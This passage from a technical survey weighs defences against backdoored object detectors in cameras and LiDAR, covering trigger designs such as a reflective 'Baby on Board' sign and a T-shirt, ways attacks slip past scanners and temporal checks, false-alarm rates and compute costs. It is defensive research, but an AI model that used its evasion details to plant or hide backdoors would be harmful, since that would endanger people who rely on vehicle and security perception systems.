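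The tests used recorded ship tracks in place of radar, with simulated attacks added. A check of how fast boats were approaching the protected site flagged 94 to 95% of those that the camera had labelled as recreational and that headed straight for the site at 15 to 20 knots. A check of speed alone flagged 12% of them. Together, the two checks raised false alarms for 4.9% of ordinary boats and 12.3% of recreational ones. An attacker who stays below both limits escapes detection, but needs at least about 31 minutes to cover 6 nautical miles.

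The threat in these tests was a disguised boat, but the check uses only the label and the motion, so it would treat a false label from a backdoor the same way. It can help only if the true and false classes move differently. For example, a walking person labeled a "dining table", as in *TransCAB*, would soon look suspicious, but a stop sign labeled as a speed-limit sign would not, because both kinds of sign stand still.

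An attacker can also target the second sensor. In *MOBA* (2026), Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues planted a backdoor in detectors that use LiDAR, a scanner that measures distance with laser pulses. The trigger is a "Baby on Board" sign with a coating that reflects the laser strongly. The sign makes the detector shrink the box it draws around a car or miss the car. The researchers trained the detectors with simulated triggers and tested them on about 500 real recordings from a LiDAR and a camera.

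A model that combines LiDAR with camera images learned the box-shrinking backdoor through the LiDAR, even though the camera images in training contained no trigger. The attack had a success rate of 95.9%. But paper copies of the sign without the coating had success rates between 46 and 51%, so some of the measured effect may come from ordinary errors in the boxes or from the sign's shape.

This kind of fusion model combines data from the two sensors into one result, so there is no separate camera result to compare. A separately trained camera detector running beside it should still find the car at its normal size, and the disagreement could raise an alarm. The attacker would then have to plant a second backdoor in the camera detector and use a sign that triggers both backdoors.

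## How the checks hold up with real cameras

Researchers have filmed several backdoor triggers and tested many defences, but have seldom tested a defence on a filmed trigger. The table shows what they have tried against the main attacks from earlier sections. "Digital" covers edited image files and unedited photographs from a dataset. ODSCAN and DistScan are scanners that inspect a whole model before use.

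| Attack | Trigger in the attack's own tests | Defences tried | Trigger in the defence tests | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDet, four goals | Digital | Detector Cleanse, TRACE, DistScan | Digital | TRACE and DistScan well above chance, Detector Cleanse disputed |
| Detector Collapse | Digital and filmed | TRACE, module inconsistency analysis, ODSCAN, DistScan | Digital | TRACE and DistScan mostly worked, ODSCAN found nothing |
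| T-shirt, Ma and colleagues | Filmed | Retraining on clean images | Filmed | Attack success fell from 99% to 78.5% |
| Person under an umbrella, Zhao and colleagues | Filmed | Detector Cleanse, saliency maps | Not stated | Detector Cleanse missed at least 25 of 30 images |
| Overlapping objects, *Phantom* | Digital, with outdoor demonstrations | ODSCAN, Detector Cleanse, blur, JPEG compression | Digital | None worked |
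| BadDet+, Dunnett and colleagues | Stamped and photographed | Retraining, JPEG compression | Not stated | Much of the backdoor survived |
| Mug, Liu and colleagues | Pasted photographs | None | – | – |

The retraining of the T-shirt detector is the only defence test in the table that clearly used filmed triggers, and it was done to add two classes rather than to remove a backdoor. No published study appears to have tested TRACE on filmed triggers, and only its designers appear to have tried to defeat it. Dunnett and colleagues left tests of TRACE and other test-time detectors to future work. Wang and colleagues cite TRACE but compare DistScan only with other methods that check whole models.

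The evidence on combination triggers is discouraging but thin. Zhao and colleagues suggest that Detector Cleanse fails on the umbrella because blending features into a box breaks the combination, so the false label is no longer unusually stable. Narrowing the range of acceptable entropy and blending in more features did not help. They also computed saliency maps, which show the parts of an image that influenced a detection, and found no suspicious concentration around the person or the umbrella. Their paper lists the scanner Django among the defences that the attack evades, but supports this with an argument rather than test results.

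*Phantom* reports that its attack also survives existing defences. According to a third-party summary of *Phantom*, Detector Cleanse accepted every COCO image on Faster R-CNN, whether triggered or clean. The supplement to *Phantom* proposes a separate module that would examine the detector's boxes and scores for signs of the attack, but reports no test of it. The module would concentrate on the trigger, victim and target classes, which a defender would not normally know, and COCO's 80 classes allow 492,960 ordered triples of distinct classes.

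### How imaging conditions affect ordinary detections

A consistency check requires knowing how much ordinary detections vary, which depends on the camera and the scene. Nobody appears to have measured how this variation affects the checks with a backdoored detector, so the following estimates are inferred from how the checks calculate their scores.

Many detectors turn a raw score $z$ into a confidence $c$ with the sigmoid function. A small change in $z$ then changes $c$ by about $c(1-c)$ times as much, so

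$$\mathrm{Var}(c)\approx\left[c(1-c)\right]^2\,\mathrm{Var}(z)$$

Suppose that blending in new backgrounds shifts the raw score of every car with a standard deviation of 0.8. The confidence of a nearby car at 0.97 would then have a variance of about 0.0005, and that of a distant car at 0.6 would have a variance of about 0.037. The trigger in TRACE's demonstration had a variance of 0.008, so the nearby car's lower variance would make it look more suspicious than the trigger, unless the similarity filter removed it. If distance lowered the trigger's confidence to 0.6, the trigger would look like an ordinary distant car.

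The same assumption has the opposite effect on a check that flags disagreement. If the raw scores vary from frame to frame by the same amount and follow a normal distribution, the distant car's confidence drops below a threshold of 0.5 in 31% of frames, while the nearby car's almost never does. A temporal check would therefore raise most of its false alarms on distant objects, while TRACE's background test would raise most of its false alarms on close, clear ones.

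| Condition | Effect on ordinary detections | Check that flags disagreement | Check that flags agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Confidence falls towards the threshold | More false alarms | Fewer false alarms, more missed triggers |
| Motion blur | Some frames are much worse than others | More false alarms between frames | More missed triggers |
| Low light | Noise changes from frame to frame | More false alarms | Depends on how the check alters the image |
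| Video compression | Detail varies with how the software stored the frame | More false alarms between frames | Small triggers may lose their effect |
| Occlusion | Real objects disappear or score lower | More false alarms, unless the check excuses hidden objects | Fewer false alarms, more missed triggers |

SCALE-UP could wrongly flag clean objects in low light. Its strongest brightening turns much of a daylight image white, but it raises a night-time pixel of 0.05 only to 0.55, which could make the scene easier to recognise. Clean objects would then keep their labels in every copy, which SCALE-UP treats as suspicious.

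TRACE has the reverse problem at night. It blends backgrounds into the image, and at the 15% used in its designers' demonstration, a dark pixel of 0.05 contributes about 0.04 to the result, while a background pixel of medium brightness contributes 0.075. The background then dominates, and the detector's confidence in a trigger may vary as much as its confidence in anything else. TRACE's other test pastes in a stop sign after the camera has recorded the scene, so the sign is easier to recognise. But that test also counts objects that appear as the sign moves, and a distant pedestrian with confidence near the threshold might appear by chance.

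Occlusion makes Phantom harder to catch with a temporal check, which does not flag a pedestrian who vanishes behind another object. Phantom makes a pedestrian vanish when their box overlaps a car's, so the check could miss the attack. To catch it, the check would have to determine whether the pedestrian was in front of the car or behind it, which it cannot do from two overlapping boxes alone.

Bad conditions can also help the defender. Qian and colleagues suggest that a trigger disturbed by physical conditions activates the backdoor less strongly, so the box with the true label can again score highest. In a video, the label might then switch as the light or viewing angle changed, which a temporal check could detect. Their attack trains the detector on disturbed triggers to prevent this weaker activation, which would remove much of that evidence.

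### A thousand alarms an hour

At 30 frames a second, a check that wrongly flags 1% of clean frames raises 1,080 false alarms an hour, or about 26,000 a day.

Suppose someone in a trigger T-shirt crosses the camera's view once a day, for ten seconds, or 300 frames. At a false alarm rate of 1%, a method as accurate as TRACE would flag roughly 30% of those frames. The operator would get about 90 correct alerts and 26,000 false ones a day, so about one alert in 290 would be correct.

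Grouping alerts would make the output easier to handle, because neighbouring frames tend to produce the same mistake. If an average false alarm lasted three seconds, the 1,080 frames flagged each hour would come from 12 incidents.

A defender could also require three flagged frames in a row. If errors were independent, this would leave about one false alarm every nine hours. But errors that last 90 frames would all meet this requirement, so the operator would still get the same 12 incidents an hour. Requiring more frames in a row removes more false alarms but delays the response to a real trigger.

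### The cost of 80 extra detector runs

At 30 frames a second, TRACE's 30 background blends and 50 stop-sign copies for each frame require

$$30\times(30+50)=2{,}400$$

extra detector runs a second. At 6.3 milliseconds per image, the speed of YOLOv5 on a fast graphics card in the Detector Collapse tests, one second of video would need about 15 seconds of processing. Keeping up would take about 15 such cards for each camera. Processing several images together could lower this number, while a slower detector would raise it.

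One card could check a single frame in about half a second, so a realistic system would check only some of the frames. If each check detects the trigger with probability $r$, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one of $m$ checks succeeds is

$$1-(1-r)^m$$

Checking one frame a second would cut false alarms from 1,080 to 36 an hour. With $r=0.3$, the system would catch a person who stays in view for ten seconds in 97% of cases if the ten checks were independent. But the frames show the same shirt in the same light, and if the checks all succeed or fail together, the chance is only 30%.

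Sampling suits a fixed security camera better than a car. At 80 km/h, a car travels 22 metres between checks one second apart. A small sticker that is detectable only within 10 metres would be in range for 0.45 seconds, so more than half the time no check would happen in that window. A check that took another half second to finish would also be too late for the car to brake.

A test that needs less computing could decide when to run TRACE, as ADAV's first stage does for its second. TRACE would then run mostly when an object vanishes or its label changes. This would miss triggers present from the start, so the system would still need some checks at random times, which would also make it harder for an attacker to pass between checks.

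### Setting a threshold without examples of the trigger

In *DetectViT*'s tests on transformer-based image models, TeCo had an AUROC of 0.89 against one attack but falsely flagged 39.5% of clean images. Across three attacks, false positive rates were 40 to 62% for TeCo and 31 to 65% for SCALE-UP. At the lowest of these rates, checking every frame from a camera running at 30 frames a second would produce more than 33,000 false alarms an hour.

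*DetectViT* sets its thresholds using only 64 to 128 clean images. It computes two scores from the model's attention on each image and places each threshold three standard deviations above that score's mean. If the scores follow a normal distribution, only about 0.13% of clean images should exceed each threshold. Against one attack, the method detected every triggered image and falsely flagged 0.17% of clean ones. At 30 frames a second, that rate would produce about 184 false alarms an hour. The tests covered image classification and captioning, not object detection.

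The calibration images also have to resemble what the camera will record. Suppose a suspicion score averages 0.03 by day and 0.06 at night, with a standard deviation of 0.01 both times. A threshold set three standard deviations above the daytime average would be 0.06, which would flag about half of all frames at night. Separate thresholds for day and night would help, though rain, snow and headlights could cause similar shifts.

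Proving that false alarms are rare takes a lot of clean video. If a check raises no alarm on $n$ independent clean frames, the defender can be 95% confident that its true false positive rate is below $3/n$. To show that it causes no more than one false alarm an hour at 30 frames a second, the defender needs 324,000 independent frames without an alarm. That would be three hours of video if every frame were independent, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical. If only one frame every ten seconds adds new information, the defender needs more than five weeks of video.

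### Searching a model for a trigger

Scanning the model before use avoids many of these problems. The defender scans it once, on chosen images, so the amount of computation does not depend on the frame rate. A false alarm leads the defender to wrongly reject one model. The scan also does not need a camera to record the attacker's trigger.

ODSCAN and Django try to reconstruct the trigger, a technique called trigger inversion. The scanner adds a random pattern to clean images, measures how much it changes the detector's output and adjusts the pattern to increase the effect. Django, published by Shen and colleagues in 2023, flags a model as backdoored if an unusually small pattern is enough to change the output, according to Zhao and colleagues. ODSCAN uses the reconstructed trigger's success rate. In the test described in the summary of *Phantom*, that rate stayed below 90%, so ODSCAN classified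 the model as clean. Both scanners need clean images and access to the model's internal parameters.

The search is harder for detectors than for classifiers. Cheng and colleagues point out that a scanner must account for which boxes an attack might affect and whether it moves them. With 80 classes, there are already 6,320 ways to turn one class into another. ODSCAN shortens the search by assuming that the trigger is local and that the attack changes one particular class into another.

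These assumptions explain some of ODSCAN's failures. Wang and colleagues report that it searches for a patch of a single colour, so it does not find patterned triggers such as a chessboard. Increasing the number of search steps from 30 to 100 did not help. ODSCAN is not designed to detect scene-wide attacks, but it also did poorly in 18 further settings, with a mean AUROC of 0.58. Those settings included some of the more local attacks from BadDet.

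### Looking for a shift in the predicted classes

DistScan, which Wang and colleagues published in August 2026, checks how often a detector predicts each class instead of searching for a trigger. It relies on the observation that backdoor training changes these frequencies, even on clean images. The change is visible among the candidate boxes before non-maximum suppression removes most of them. A backdoor that relabels objects as "person" tends to produce too many "person" candidates, and one that hides people tends to produce too few.

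The method has four steps:

1. Run the detector on a few hundred clean images and collect its candidates.
2. Discard candidates with a confidence below 0.0005.
3. Calculate each class's share of the remaining candidates.
4. Compare these shares with the classes' shares of the labelled objects in the training data.

The comparison uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For predicted shares $B$ and training shares $R$, with $M=(B+R)/2$, it is

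$$\mathrm{JS}(B,R)=\frac{1}{2}\sum_i B_i\log_2\frac{B_i}{M_i}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i R_i\log_2\frac{R_i}{M_i}$$

The divergence is zero if the shares are identical. Suppose the training objects were 60% people, 30% cars and 10% dogs. A clean detector whose candidates are 62% people, 29% cars and 9% dogs has a divergence of about 0.0004. A backdoored detector with 75%, 19% and 6% has a divergence of about 0.019, roughly 50 times as large.

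Wang and colleagues tested DistScan on 216 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN models with scene-wide backdoors and 72 clean ones. Its average accuracy was 97%. The detection rates imply that it missed 12 of the backdoored models, and it wrongly flagged a clean model in one of the 12 settings. The scan used 200 or 800 cropped objects for Faster R-CNN, depending on the dataset. A detector that takes 6.3 milliseconds per image would process 800 crops in about five seconds.

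The 97% is a best case, because Wang and colleagues tuned the thresholds on the tested models. The method is also sensitive to other settings. For Faster R-CNN on COCO, raising the minimum confidence from 0.0005 to 0.001 lowered accuracy from 95% to 68%, and using random full images instead of cropped objects lowered it to 69%. A defender with an unfamiliar detector would have to choose these settings without knowing which models are backdoored. Wang and colleagues also describe setting the detection threshold from clean models alone, but the defender would need several clean models of a similar design.

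Narrower backdoors are harder to find. In the 18 further settings, which also included YOLOv8 and DETR, DistScan's mean AUROC was 0.87. The T-shirt backdoor might cause an even smaller shift, because it hides only people wearing a particular shirt and the detector still learns to find everyone else. Nobody appears to have tested DistScan on the T-shirt, mug or umbrella backdoors.

DistScan needs the candidate boxes and the number of training objects in each class, but not the model's internal parameters. Many online detection services return only the final boxes. A malicious provider can also publish false class counts that match its detector's shifted predictions, and the test on 288 models did not include such an attacker.
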